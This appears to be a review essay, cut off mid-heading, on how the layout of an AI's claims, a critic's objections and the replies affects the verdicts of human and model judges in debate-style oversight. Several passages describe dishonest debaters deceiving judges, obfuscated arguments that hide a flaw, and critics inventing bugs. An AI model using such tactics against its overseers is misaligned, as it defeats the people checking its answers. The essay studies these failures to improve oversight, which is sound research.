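# How the layout of claims and rebuttals affects the verdicts of people and models who judge AI output

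## What is compared: one dispute, several layouts

The layout of a dispute is the way its claims, the objections to those claims and the replies to the objections are arranged for a reader. In the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), that reader is a judge, a person or language model who must decide whether an AI system's answer is right. The judge may read the AI's whole case and then the whole case against it, read each objection directly under the claim it attacks, or look at a diagram. The wording can be the same in every layout, but few experiments have directly tested whether judges then reach the right verdict equally often.

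### Why judges need help

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by how a person can supervise them. A person can demonstrate some tasks. For others, such as a robot's backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise when it goes well. In a third kind, the answers have flaws too subtle for the judge to spot alone. Another AI can point out a flaw, but that criticism may itself be mistaken, so someone has to point out the mistake, and the chain of criticisms can go on for a long time.

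Volume makes reviewing harder, even for competent reviewers. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Each reviewer's load of proposed code changes roughly doubled. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

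Irving and his co-authors proposed AI debate as a remedy, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less or is less capable than they are. The debaters state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks a winner. In the paper's example about where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought about passports but can rule on that last step. The method depends on the empirical assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

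Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge may ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge, except that a real chatbot need not be wrong half the time.

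Critique lies between the two. A critic is an AI that examines another AI's answer and tells the judge whether and where it is wrong. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people looking for flaws in answers found about 50% more of them with a critic's help. Critics also invent flaws, and McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, warned that an invented bug can lead reviewers into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. One safeguard is to let the first AI reply to the critique. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model with a weaker model as its judge and compared three versions, in which the judge read only a solution, a solution and a critique, or a solution, a critique and a rebuttal. These versions differ in how much the judge reads, whereas a comparison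 of layouts presents the same material in different arrangements.

### The dispute

Suppose a town council asks an AI system whether to repair or replace an old footbridge. The AI answers "repair it" and makes three claims. A critic objects to each, and the AI replies.

| Claim | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| C1. The last inspection found rust only on the railings. | O1. The inspectors never looked under the deck. | R1. A drone filmed the underside in March, and the film shows no rust. |
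| C2. Repair costs a third as much as a new bridge. | O2. That figure leaves out four months of closure. | R2. Building a new bridge would close the crossing for nine months. |
| C3. The repaired bridge will last twenty years. | O3. Only if the town repaints it every five years, which it has never done. | R3. The repair contract includes the repainting. |

The same nine items can reach the judge in at least four ways:

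```
Block:        C1 C2 C3 | O1 O2 O3 | R1 R2 R3

Interleaved:  C1 O1 R1 | C2 O2 R2 | C3 O3 R3

Two columns:  The AI      The critic
              C1          O1
              R1
              C2          O2
              R2
              C3          O3
              R3

Map:          "Repair it"
                |--- C1 <--- O1 <--- R1
                |--- C2 <--- O2 <--- R2
                |--- C3 <--- O3 <--- R3
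```

In the block layout C1 is the first item and O1 the fourth, so each objection comes three items after its claim. In the interleaved layout it comes immediately after. For an answer with n claims, the block layout puts each objection n items after its claim and each reply n items after its objection, while the interleaved layout keeps both distances at one. With twenty claims, the judge of a block layout reads nineteen other claims between C1 and O1, and must either remember C1 or scroll back to it. Irving and his co-authors imagined a judge who can follow only three consecutive statements at a time. That judge would never see C1 and O1 together in the block layout, but would see each claim with its objection and reply in the interleaved one.

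The two layouts are identical when there is only one claim. The original proposal in the debate literature leaves nothing to interleave, because its debates follow one line of argument. A debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win, and loses by switching to a new argument. Layout becomes a choice when the judge receives several points at once, as with a long AI answer and a list of criticisms.

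Interleaving also has drawbacks. It breaks up the AI's case, which may have been easier to assess as a whole, and it has no single place for an objection that applies to several claims. O1 bears on C3 as well as C1, since a bridge with a rusty deck would hardly last twenty years, so an interleaved text has to repeat O1 or file it under one claim. An argument map is a diagram with statements in boxes and lines showing which statements support or attack which others. In the sketch above, plain lines mark support and arrows mark attack, so O1 only needs a second arrow. The map therefore shows connections that plain prose may leave the judge to work out, and it doesn't set a reading order.

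A two-column layout lets the judge choose the reading order. Reading across the rows gives C1, O1 and R1 in the interleaved order. Reading down the left column and then the right gives a block layout in which every reply comes before the objection it answers.

That second path shows how layout can change who has the last word. On all three points, it passes from the critic to the AI when the text is read across the rows instead of down the columns. The same thing happens when a designer turns a strict two-block text, with the AI's whole case followed by the critic's, into an interleaved text that ends every point with the AI's reply. If the judge then accepts more answers, the cause may be the shorter distance, or it may be an order effect, which is a change of verdict that order alone produces, through either primacy (what came first weighs more) or recency (what came last weighs more).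 The nine-item block layout above partly avoids this problem, because the AI's reply comes last on every point there too. But the AI's three replies also stand together at the end, where recency could favour them as a group.

### Who saw what, what the judge reads first, and when the judge answers

Studies of debate often vary several things under one name, including what each debater has seen before writing. In simultaneous debate, both debaters write their speeches for a round without seeing the other's speech for that round. In sequential debate, the second debater sees the first debater's speech before writing. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the two. They placed one debater, Alice, above the other, Bob, in both transcripts, so the judge's reading order stayed the same. In sequential debate, however, Bob could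 rebut Alice's final speech, while she could not rebut his. "Sequential" here refers to the order in which the debaters write, not to showing the judge one case after the other.

The reading order can also change while the text stays fixed. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had debaters write simultaneously, then gave each finished debate to a language-model judge twice, swapping the debaters' order the second time because of position bias, a model judge's tendency to prefer an option for its place in the prompt. The swap isolates the effect of who comes first, but it does not test distance, since each speech stays as far from its rebuttal as before. Speeches in these debates could run to 150 words, enough for several claims, so a transcript arranged in rounds falls between a block layout and an interleaved one.

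*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a useful control called double consultancy. Two consultants argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, and the judge reads both sets together. The judge can compare two full cases, as in a debate, but neither case rebuts the other. Any difference in accuracy between double consultancy and debate therefore comes from how seeing the opponent's speeches changes what the writers say. Layout studies need the opposite control, which keeps the words the same and changes where they appear.

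Layouts also differ in when the judge gives a verdict. In the holiday example, a judge may choose Bali after the opening statements, Alaska after the passport objection, and Bali again after the reply. Irving and his co-authors suggested asking the judge's opinion after different statements, to see whether the debate was settling. Michael and colleagues let their judges decide after each round whether to stop, with a small deduction from the judge's score for continuing. In a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could expose the other's lies. Khan's judges answered after the last round. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked for a verdict both before and after the debate, which shows how many people changed their minds and in which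 direction.

The effect of layout is easily confused with the effect of when judges decide. An interleaved page encourages the judge to settle the question of rust, then cost, then lifespan. A block layout gives the judge little chance to settle any of these before the objections begin. If an experimenter asks for a rating after every interleaved point but only one overall verdict after the blocks, the difference in questioning alone could produce a difference between the groups.

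### Right verdicts and two ways of being wrong

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. A judge of a single answer can accept a bad one, so that the town repairs a bridge it should have torn down, or reject a good one, so that the town pays for a new bridge it did not need. When the judge must choose between two opposing answers, a wrong choice both accepts the bad answer and rejects the good one.

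Changing the layout can change many verdicts without changing accuracy. Suppose a judge reviews 100 answers, half of them right. With layout A, the judge accepts 40 of the 50 right answers and 15 of the 50 wrong ones, which makes 75 correct verdicts. Layout B makes the objections more persuasive, and the judge accepts 30 right answers and 5 wrong ones, which also makes 75 correct verdicts. At least 20 verdicts have changed because the judge is more suspicious with layout B, but the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

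Which of these layouts looks more accurate depends on how many of the answers are right. If 90 of the 100 are right and the judge still accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates, layout A yields 79 correct verdicts and layout B yields 63. If only 10 are right, layout A yields 71 and layout B yields 87. An experimenter who uses equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as most debate studies do, would find the two layouts equally accurate.

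Real data show the same split. In the consultancies that Michael and his co-authors ran with human experts, judges were right 74% of the time, but experts who argued for the wrong answer deceived them in 40% of cases. With the language model GPT-4 as consultant, the pattern reversed. Judges were right in 87% of the cases where it defended the wrong answer and in 74% of those where it defended the right one, so they were too distrustful of the honest consultant. It therefore helps to report both error rates, or a measure that reflects both. Kenton and colleagues, in their 2026 training study, used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes into account all four combinations of right or wrong answer and acceptance or rejection, and is less distorted than accuracy when one kind of answer is more common.

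A judge may also remember an interleaved dispute better or find it easier to follow, but neither means the verdict is more accurate. A persuasive wrong answer can also be very easy to follow.

### How many verdicts a test needs

Suppose one layout gives 70% accuracy and another 75%. A gain of five points would be well worth having for something as cheap as rearranging text, and it is hard to detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the two formulas needed. The standard error of a proportion p from n independent verdicts is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the standard error of a difference is the square root of the two squared errors added together. Here that comes to

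√((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25)/n) = √(0.3975/n).

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. For an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power), the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.80 in total. For a true gap of 0.05, solving 0.05 = 2.80 × √(0.3975/n) gives n ≈ 1,250 verdicts per layout, or 2,500 for the comparison. The software library *evalci* (2026) automates such calculations.

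Human trials of debate have been far smaller. Michael and his co-authors collected between 76 and 154 judgments per condition. Carro and colleagues collected 507 over five conditions, about a hundred each. With a hundred verdicts per layout, a trial has 80% power only for gaps of around 16 points or more, such as 70% against 86%. Trials of this size can detect a large effect, but finding no significant difference between two layouts does not rule out a five-point gain.

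The figure of 1,250 also assumes that the verdicts are independent, which they rarely are. Verdicts from the same person, for example, reflect that person's habits. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the standard correction from survey sampling, which multiplies the required sample by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of verdicts in each cluster and ρ is the correlation among them. With ten verdicts per person and a correlation of only 0.1, the required number of verdicts rises from 1,250 to 2,375. Using language models as judges makes it easier to collect many verdicts but doesn't remove this problem. Carro's team analysed more than 75,000 model verdicts, but all of them concern 100 subtopics within ten topics. Miller found that the standard error on one reading benchmark tripled once he accounted for questions that shared a passage.

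Pairing reduces the sample size needed. If the same disputes appear in both layouts, the experimenter can compare verdicts dispute by dispute, and the hard disputes no longer add noise to the difference between layouts. At a correlation of 0.5 between the paired verdicts, the required sample size falls by about half. A language model can judge the footbridge dispute afresh in each layout, but a person who has read it once cannot, so in a human trial the experimenter has to give the two versions to different people.

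## Theory: what layout should and should not change

According to two well-developed theories of how to weigh evidence, Bayesian probability and formal argumentation, layout should not affect a verdict. A judge who followed either one perfectly would give the same verdict on the footbridge whether the nine items were presented in blocks, interleaved or as a map. Real judges forget items and miss connections between them, so layout can affect their verdicts.

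### The Bayesian judge

A Bayesian judge starts with some probability that the answer is right and revises it as each item comes in. The rule is simplest in odds:

```
odds after reading = odds before × LR1 × LR2 × ... × LRk
```

LR is an item's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the judge is to see that item if the answer is right than if it is wrong. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and reads two claims with a ratio of 3 each and two objections with a ratio of 1/3 each. With the claims first, the odds go from 1 to 3, 9, 3 and back to 1. With the objections first, they go from 1 to 1/3, 1/9, 1/3 and back to 1. Either way the judge ends at a probability of 0.5, because a product does not depend on the order of its factors. Order still makes no difference when items overlap. If two inspection reports repeat each other, whichever one the judge reads second has a ratio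 closer to 1, but the product for the pair is the same in either order.

This holds only if the judge has taken in every item and the arrangement carries no information of its own. The arrangement can carry information when the writers chose their words to suit the layout. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) describes a game in which two contestants have the same five sticks, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant earns money if the judge believes the sticks average more than five inches, the other if the judge believes they average less, and each may show one stick. Taken at face value, a six-inch stick from the first contestant raises the expected average to 5.2, because the other four should average five inches. But if the contestant has shown the longest stick, the other four are all six inches or shorter and should average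 about 3.5, so the expected average drops to about 4. Participants who expected contestants to show their strongest evidence took the six-inch stick as a sign that the average was below five.

A judge can reason about critics in the same way. If a critic can choose any objection to the answer and raises a weak one, the answer is probably good. If a form requires an objection under every claim, the critic has to write weak ones for the sound claims, so a weak objection to one claim is no reason to trust the others. A Bayesian judge can therefore reasonably let layout affect the verdict when the writers wrote for that layout. If an experimenter only rearranges a finished text, and the judge knows this, the new layout gives the judge no reason to change the verdict.

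People don't reason this way about a long AI answer. Sadler (2019) argues in *A Practical Guide to Updating Beliefs from Contradictory Evidence* that careful Bayesian reasoning would mean assessing every reason why a claim could be false or misleading, which is not feasible when people cannot verify what they read. Instead, they trust certain sources and treat what those sources tell them as if they had observed it themselves. This shortcut causes problems when trusted sources contradict each other, as they do in every debate.

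### Formal argumentation and the cost of a missed connection

Formal argumentation is the branch of AI research that studies how to calculate which arguments survive a dispute. Amgoud, Doder and Lagasquie-Schiex (2026), in *Gradual Semantics for Weighted Higher-Order Argumentation Frameworks*, sort its methods into three families. Extension semantics pick out sets of arguments that a person can accept together, gradual semantics give each argument a number for its strength, and ranking semantics order the arguments from strongest to weakest. All three take as input a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which, sometimes with starting weights or links of support, but not the arguments' positions on the page.

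Quantitative Argumentation Debate, or QuAD, is a widely used gradual method. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, give its rule. Each argument a has a starting weight θ(a) between 0 and 1, and its final score σ(a) depends on the final scores of its attackers b and supporters c:

```
No attackers or supporters:  σ(a) = θ(a)
Attackers only:              σ(a) = θ(a) × Π(1 − σ(b))
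Supporters only:             σ(a) = 1 − (1 − θ(a)) × Π(1 − σ(c))
Both:                        the average of the two formulas above
```

The symbol Π means multiplying together the terms for all attackers, or for all supporters. Sanayei and colleagues work through a debate whose main claim is that random sobriety tests deter drunk driving. All starting weights are 0.5. The claim has three supporters, which end up at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and one attacker, which ends up at 0.75. The attack alone would lower the claim's score to 0.125 and the support alone would raise it to 0.859, so its final score is the average of the two, 0.492.

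In the footbridge example, C1 is the claim that the last inspection found rust only on the railings. If every starting weight is 0.5, the objection that the inspectors never looked under the deck, O1, lowers C1 to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The reply about the drone film, R1, attacks O1 and lowers it to 0.25, so C1 recovers to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. Other methods give different values. Under the extension semantics that Dung introduced in 1995, R1 restores C1 completely, because nothing attacks R1 and O1 therefore fails. But each method gives the same result for the same set of connections, whatever the layout.

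Layout can affect the result only if the judge gets the connections wrong. Here is what the QuAD rule gives for four readings of the same three sentences:

| How the judge connects the items | Score of C1 |
|---|---|
| O1 attacks C1, and R1 attacks O1 | 0.375 |
| O1 attacks C1, and the judge never connects R1 to anything | 0.25 |
| The judge connects neither O1 nor R1 to C1 | 0.5 |
| O1 attacks C1, and the judge takes R1 as separate support for C1 | 0.5 |

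A missed connection can make a judge too hard on the AI's claim, C1, if the judge forgets the reply, or too easy on it, if the judge forgets the objection. The mistake in the last row is easy to make in a block layout, because R1, read far from O1, looks like new evidence that the bridge is sound rather than a reply that fills the gap O1 pointed out.

The interleaved layout can hide that O1 also attacks C3. O1 and O3 both attack C3, and the replies lower each objection to 0.25, so C3 scores 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.281. A judge who sees O1 only under C1 doesn't count it against C3, and so scores C3 at 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375.

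Some replies don't fit either layout well. R2 accepts O2's point that repair would close the crossing for four months, but adds that building a new bridge would close it for nine. It therefore attacks the relevance of the closure to the choice. Amgoud and colleagues study disputes in which an argument can attack an attack. In one of their examples, about whether to replace a washing machine, a speaker defends the case for a new one by questioning the reliability of a repair website, and so targets the link between two arguments. In a map drawn this way, R2's arrow ends on the arrow from O2 to C2. A judge who reads R2 as a denial of O2 may reject R2, since the repair would close the crossing.

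QuAD is a standard for consistency, and a limited one. Sanayei and colleagues gave every argument a starting weight of 0.5 because their data held no weights, and they acknowledge that real arguments differ in initial strength. The scores measure how well a claim stands up within the debate, so a false claim that nobody attacks keeps its full weight. (Language models' own rankings of arguments agreed with QuAD's only moderately in their tests.)

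### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, presented in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), says that people revise a belief by keeping a single number, the current strength of belief, and adjusting it with each new item, which saves memory. *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2016), a study of how people learn about causes, suggests that the more people would have to store, the greater the pressure to adjust step by step.

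Let S be the current belief, from 0 to 1, and s the strength of the new item, from −1 for strong evidence against the answer to +1 for strong evidence in its favour. The step-by-step formulas are:

```
Item against the answer:  new S = S + α × S × s
Item for the answer:      new S = S + β × (1 − S) × s
```

The sensitivities α and β, also between 0 and 1, set how strongly the judge reacts to negative and positive evidence. Barnett and colleagues give the version in which both are 1. Because of the multiplier, a negative item removes a share of the existing belief, so it lowers belief more when belief is high, and a positive item removes a share of the remaining doubt, so it raises belief more when belief is low. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect.

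Order therefore matters only when the evidence is mixed. Two supporting items of strength 0.2 and 0.6, for example, leave 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 of the original doubt, whichever comes first. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied this prediction to auditors. The evidence in a dispute between an AI and its critic is always mixed, so order can matter there.

Suppose a judge starts with a belief of 0.5 and sees two claims of strength +0.5 and two objections of strength −0.5, with sensitivities of 1. A single claim raises belief from 0.5 to 0.75, as a likelihood ratio of 3 would, so a Bayesian judge of the same four items ends at 0.5 in every order. The figures below are calculated from the formulas for illustration and do not come from Hogarth and Einhorn's paper or any experiment.

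| Order | Layout | Belief after each item |
|---|---|---|
| + + − − | Block, objections last | 0.750, 0.875, 0.438, **0.219** |
| − − + + | Block, claims last | 0.250, 0.125, 0.563, **0.781** |
| + − + − | Interleaved, objections last | 0.750, 0.375, 0.688, **0.344** |
| − + − + | Interleaved, claims last | 0.250, 0.625, 0.313, **0.656** |

All four orders show recency. Swapping which side comes last moves the final belief by 0.56 in the block layout and by 0.31 in the interleaved layout. Interleaving reduces this shift but doesn't eliminate it, because the last item still benefits from contrast. With weaker reactions (sensitivities of 0.5), the shifts shrink to 0.19 and 0.10.

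The number of points matters too. The next table extends the same example:

| Claims, each with one objection | Gap in the block layout | Gap in the interleaved layout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 20 | more than 0.99 | 0.33 |

As claims are added, the block gap approaches 1, which would mean that the side presented last always wins, while the interleaved gap levels off at a third. A real judge is unlikely to swing from near certainty to near disbelief because two blocks of text were swapped. But if people reason even roughly like this, an experiment with two or three short claims will understate how much layout affects verdicts on a long answer.

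The judge still has to turn these beliefs into a verdict. Suppose the judge accepts the answer whenever belief exceeds 0.5. In the example with four items, the judge then accepts the answer when a claim comes last and rejects it when an objection comes last, in both layouts. Interleaving brings the beliefs closer to 0.5 but doesn't change any of the verdicts.

Layout can change verdicts when one side has the better evidence. If each claim has a strength of 0.7 and each objection −0.4, and the objections come last, the judge ends at 0.34 in the block layout and rejects an answer that the evidence favours. In the interleaved layout, the judge ends at 0.51 and accepts it. In the reverse case, where the objections are strong and the weak claims come last, the judge wrongly accepts the answer in the block layout, at 0.66, and correctly rejects it in the interleaved one, at 0.49. When the stronger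 side comes last, both layouts lead to the right verdict. The model therefore gives a reason to expect better accuracy from interleaving in disputes where the weaker side comes last.

All of this assumes a judge who updates after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn distinguished that procedure from answering at the end, where the judge first combines all the items and then makes one adjustment to the starting belief S₀:

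```
final S = S₀ + w × [s(x1, ..., xk) − R]
```

Here s(x1, ..., xk) is the combined strength of the items, R is the reference point the judge measures it against, and w is the weight of the adjustment. If the judge weighs the four items equally, their combined strength is zero. If R is also zero, belief stays at 0.5 in all four orders, so layout has no effect.

People do not always manage to combine the items, however. For short, simple material, Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency from people who answer step by step and primacy from people who answer at the end. For complex material they expected recency in both cases, because keeping everything in mind is so demanding that people go back to adjusting their judgment item by item. A long AI answer with many criticisms would seem to count as complex. But Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, found recency in a criminal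 case only when people answered after each item. If interleaving leads people to settle one point at a time, it would reduce recency in people who already judge item by item, and produce it in people who would otherwise have waited until the end to judge.

### Rival predictions about interleaving

The most obvious argument for interleaving is that the judge has less to remember. When O1 comes directly after C1, the judge can check whether it answers the claim and notice if the critic has misquoted it. If this is right, interleaving should reduce both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers, and its advantage should grow with the number of claims. The advantage should shrink or vanish when the whole dispute fits on one screen, because proximity helps little when the judge can see everything at once.

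However, a case may lose something when a designer splits it up. In Pennington and Hastie's story model, a theory from jury research, jurors fit the evidence into a coherent account of what happened. Qiao and Lagnado note that Pennington and Hastie found different decisions depending on whether the evidence followed the order of the story or the legal issues. Interleaving is closer to arrangement by issue. The three footbridge claims make a small story, in which the structure is sound, the repair is cheap and the result lasts, and an objection after each sentence interrupts it. That should make judges accept fewer answers overall. The interruption lowers accuracy when the AI's story is true and raises it when the story is smooth but false, so the overall effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right, as with any change that only makes judges more suspicious.

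Interleaving may also create a false balance between strong and weak points, because each claim gets a row that looks like the others. Suppose the drone film does not exist, so O1 is unanswered and the underside of the deck may be rusted through. The AI still wins the rows on cost and repainting. A judge who counts rows would favor repair by two to one, even though a rusted deck would be enough reason to reject it.

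QuAD illustrates the same mistake numerically. Raising O1's starting weight to 0.9 and leaving it unanswered lowers C1 to 0.05, but C2 and C3 still score 0.375 each. If O1 counts only against C1, the answer "repair it" scores 0.81. If O1 also attacks the answer directly, as it should, the answer scores 0.43. A layout that places each objection under a single claim encourages judges to reach the higher score. Block layouts have less of this problem because the critic can open with the fatal objection, say that it decides the case, and cover the rest in one sentence. Interleaving should therefore do worst where one objection matters far more than the others.

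Pairs of unequal strength raise a related difficulty. Barnett and colleagues describe a variant of the belief-adjustment model, due to McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), in which the judge compares each item with a minimum acceptable strength that depends on the evidence already presented. An item below the minimum counts against the side that offered it. If the minimum for a supporting item is 0.3 and the item's strength is 0.1, belief falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the item is mildly favourable on its own. With interleaving, the judge may compare each objection with the claim directly above it, so a weak objection to a strong claim could count against the critic. In a block layout, the judge is more likely to compare the two cases as wholes.

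If every interleaved point ends with the same side, recency favours that side throughout. With three claims and three objections of equal strength and the critic last, the illustrative belief ends at 0.12 in the block layout and 0.34 in the interleaved one. If the AI goes last in the interleaved layout, the belief ends at 0.66. On these figures, changing the last speaker has a larger effect than changing the layout.

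The two layouts can produce different final beliefs even when the same side speaks last. Suppose the AI finishes in both layouts of the nine footbridge items, and the replies count as supporting items of strength 0.5. Belief then ends at 0.89 in the block layout, where three replies in a row follow three objections, and at 0.71 in the interleaved one. A fair test therefore needs both layouts with each side going last. If an apparent benefit of interleaving reverses when the speakers swap places, the benefit came from speaking last.

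### Showing the judge only one branch

All these predictions assume that the judge reads the whole dispute, which no layout makes possible when the dispute is large enough. If an answer depends on three claims, each of those on three more, and so on for ten levels, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 claims at the bottom. Some debate designs therefore let the debaters choose one path through the tree of claims, and the judge rules on the claim at the end of it.

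*Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) discusses a recursive version of debate in which one debater supports an answer by breaking it into smaller claims. The opponent picks the claim that looks weakest, the first debater breaks that one down, and they continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. The debaters, rather than the page designer, therefore choose what the judge sees. In the footbridge example, the critic might pick C1 and drop the arguments about cost and repainting. The judge would then see only C1, O1 and R1, which read the same in a block layout and an interleaved one.

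This avoids false balance, since a sensible critic will attack the flaw that defeats the answer. It also requires the AI to set out its case so that the answer depends on every claim. Otherwise, a judge could mistakenly reject the whole answer over one false claim. For example, repair might still be the right choice even if C2 were wrong about the cost.

Barnes and Christiano identified a more serious problem, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a flaw that neither debater can locate, even though the honest one knows that the conclusion is wrong. If one of a hundred steps is flawed, an opponent who picks a step at random will find the flaw 1% of the time. Otherwise, the debate ends on a sound step and the dishonest debater wins. The judge can't solve this by believing opponents who insist there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about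 a sound argument.

Better display doesn't help with an obfuscated argument, because the debaters don't have the right objection to show. Placing an objection next to a claim helps a judge match the two once a debater has found the right objection. If the layout showed all hundred steps with an objection under each, somebody would still have to know which objection was the good one, and a map of the argument would show a hundred connections that all look fine.

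*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a way around this. One AI, the prover, breaks its case into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each and no longer has to find the faulty one. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The judge still sees one branch. An honest debater can win without vastly more computation than its opponent if the case is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. A chain of a hundred independent, necessary steps is not stable, because giving each step a probability of 0.99 instead of 1 lowers the chance that all hundred hold to 0.37.

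## Laboratory experiments on people reading opposing arguments

Psychologists have tested several of these predictions on people who read or heard both sides of a dispute. They mostly measured what people remembered or how much their opinions changed. Few of the disputes had a right answer, and when one did, the researchers seldom checked whether people reached it.

### Alternating and blocked texts

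People who read both sides of a controversy often remember more of the case they already agreed with. The experiments closest to a comparison of layouts are two that the psychologist Jennifer Wiley published in 2005. Readers showed this bias when the arguments for each side came in separate blocks, but not when she interleaved the two sides.

Mixing arguments from both sides does not always stop readers from remembering more of their own side's. In *Are Experts Unbiased?*, Wiley (1995) had 60 students read short texts on abortion or the Persian Gulf War, each with ten arguments per side mixed together. Half an hour later the students wrote down what they remembered. Undergraduates, who knew least, recalled about five of the 20 arguments, and significantly more from their own side. Graduate students reading within their own field recalled nearly ten and showed no such bias. In a second experiment,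 20 undergraduates read about whether O. J. Simpson was guilty, and those who knew less about the case recalled almost two more arguments for their own view than against it. Wiley put smooth reading ahead of strict alternation in the texts on abortion and the war, which may be why the bias remained.

The bias disappeared when Wiley showed the students a list of arguments and asked which ones had been in the text. Every group recognised 15 or 16 of the 20, with no preference for either side. The students had taken in the opposing arguments but did not think of them unprompted. Such a bias may matter less for a judge who can look back at the page.

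In 2013 Johanna Maier and Tobias Richter tested whole texts rather than single arguments. Students read two texts for each side of a controversy, either in blocks, with both texts from one side first, or alternating between sides. When the texts were in blocks, students understood their own side's texts better than the other side's, by 0.87 standard deviations, but there was no such difference when the texts alternated. Their memory for what the texts explicitly stated was better for the texts they disagreed with, but only when one of those came first, according to the summary in *Processing and Representation of Arguments in One-Sided Texts About Disputed Topics* (Wolfe, Tanner and Taylor, 2013).

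Two later studies give fuller figures. Maier, Richter and Britt (2018), in *Cognitive processes underlying the text-belief consistency effect*, tracked the eye movements of 41 psychology students who read about vaccination and global warming in two sessions. Each topic had four texts of about 600 words, and each text made four arguments. The students read the texts on one topic in blocks and those on the other in alternation, then wrote an essay on each topic, with instructions to include arguments for and against their own position. Abendroth and Richter, in *Text-belief consistency effect in adolescents´ comprehension of multiple documents from the Web*, gave longer texts on the same topics to 72 German high-school students, each of whom read about one topic in one arrangement. After every text, the students judged whether each of 24 sentences had appeared in it, and the researchers used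 the answers to score the students' understanding of what the text described.

| Readers and measure | Arrangement | Own side | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, arguments per essay (at most 8 per side) | Blocked | 2.96 | 1.56 |
| | Alternating | 2.25 | 1.62 |
| High-school students, comprehension score | Blocked | 2.07 | 1.72 |
| | Alternating | 2.00 | 1.95 |

Alternation narrowed the gap in both studies. The high-school students understood the opposing texts better and those on their own side almost as well. But the university students' essays were more balanced mainly because they cited about a quarter fewer arguments for the student's own side, with hardly any more for the other.

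More balance isn't obviously an improvement on these topics. Too few students doubted the value of vaccines or the human causes of global warming to be studied, so both teams analysed only students who leaned towards accepting them. "Own side" in the table therefore means the side that scientists regard as right. In the eye-tracking study, alternation led students to cite fewer arguments for that side. The researchers counted arguments and did not score whether the essays reached the right conclusion, so both studies measured memory or comprehension.

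The difference between the two arrangements was also small, because with four texts, swapping the second and third turns a blocked sequence into an alternating one. The texts did not answer each other, and a student in the alternating condition still read four arguments against vaccination in a row within a single text. An interleaved layout of the footbridge dispute would be a much stronger change than the one tested here.

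Alternation is usually thought to help because readers notice a conflict only when they have both statements in mind at once. The eye movements partly support this explanation. In the alternating sequence, students looked back more often at sentences they disagreed with than at sentences they agreed with, while in the blocked sequence they looked back equally often at both. Students who looked back a lot cited the two sides about equally after the alternating sequence, but those who seldom looked back favoured their own side after either sequence. Nobody assigned the students to look back, so this may only show that careful readers benefit more. Still, it suggests that placing two claims close together does little for readers who don't compare them.

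It is less clear which readers benefit, because the studies found the bias in different groups. In Wiley's experiments it appeared in people who knew little about the topic. Abendroth and Richter found it in the students who knew more, who scored 2.28 for their own side and 1.93 for the other, while those who knew less scored about 1.8 for both. Abendroth and Richter suspect that the weaker students struggled to understand the texts and that even the stronger ones were far from expert. Guessing can also distort a recognition test. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) point out that people are more likely to think they recognise a statement if it fits their beliefs, whether or not they have seen it before. The high-school test guarded against this by including sentences with new information.

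People can have good access to the arguments on both sides and still use only one side's. Wolfe and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which people could study arguments on both sides before defending an assigned position. Most looked at nearly all the arguments, but many then wrote an essay that included only arguments for their own side.

### One piece at a time or all at once

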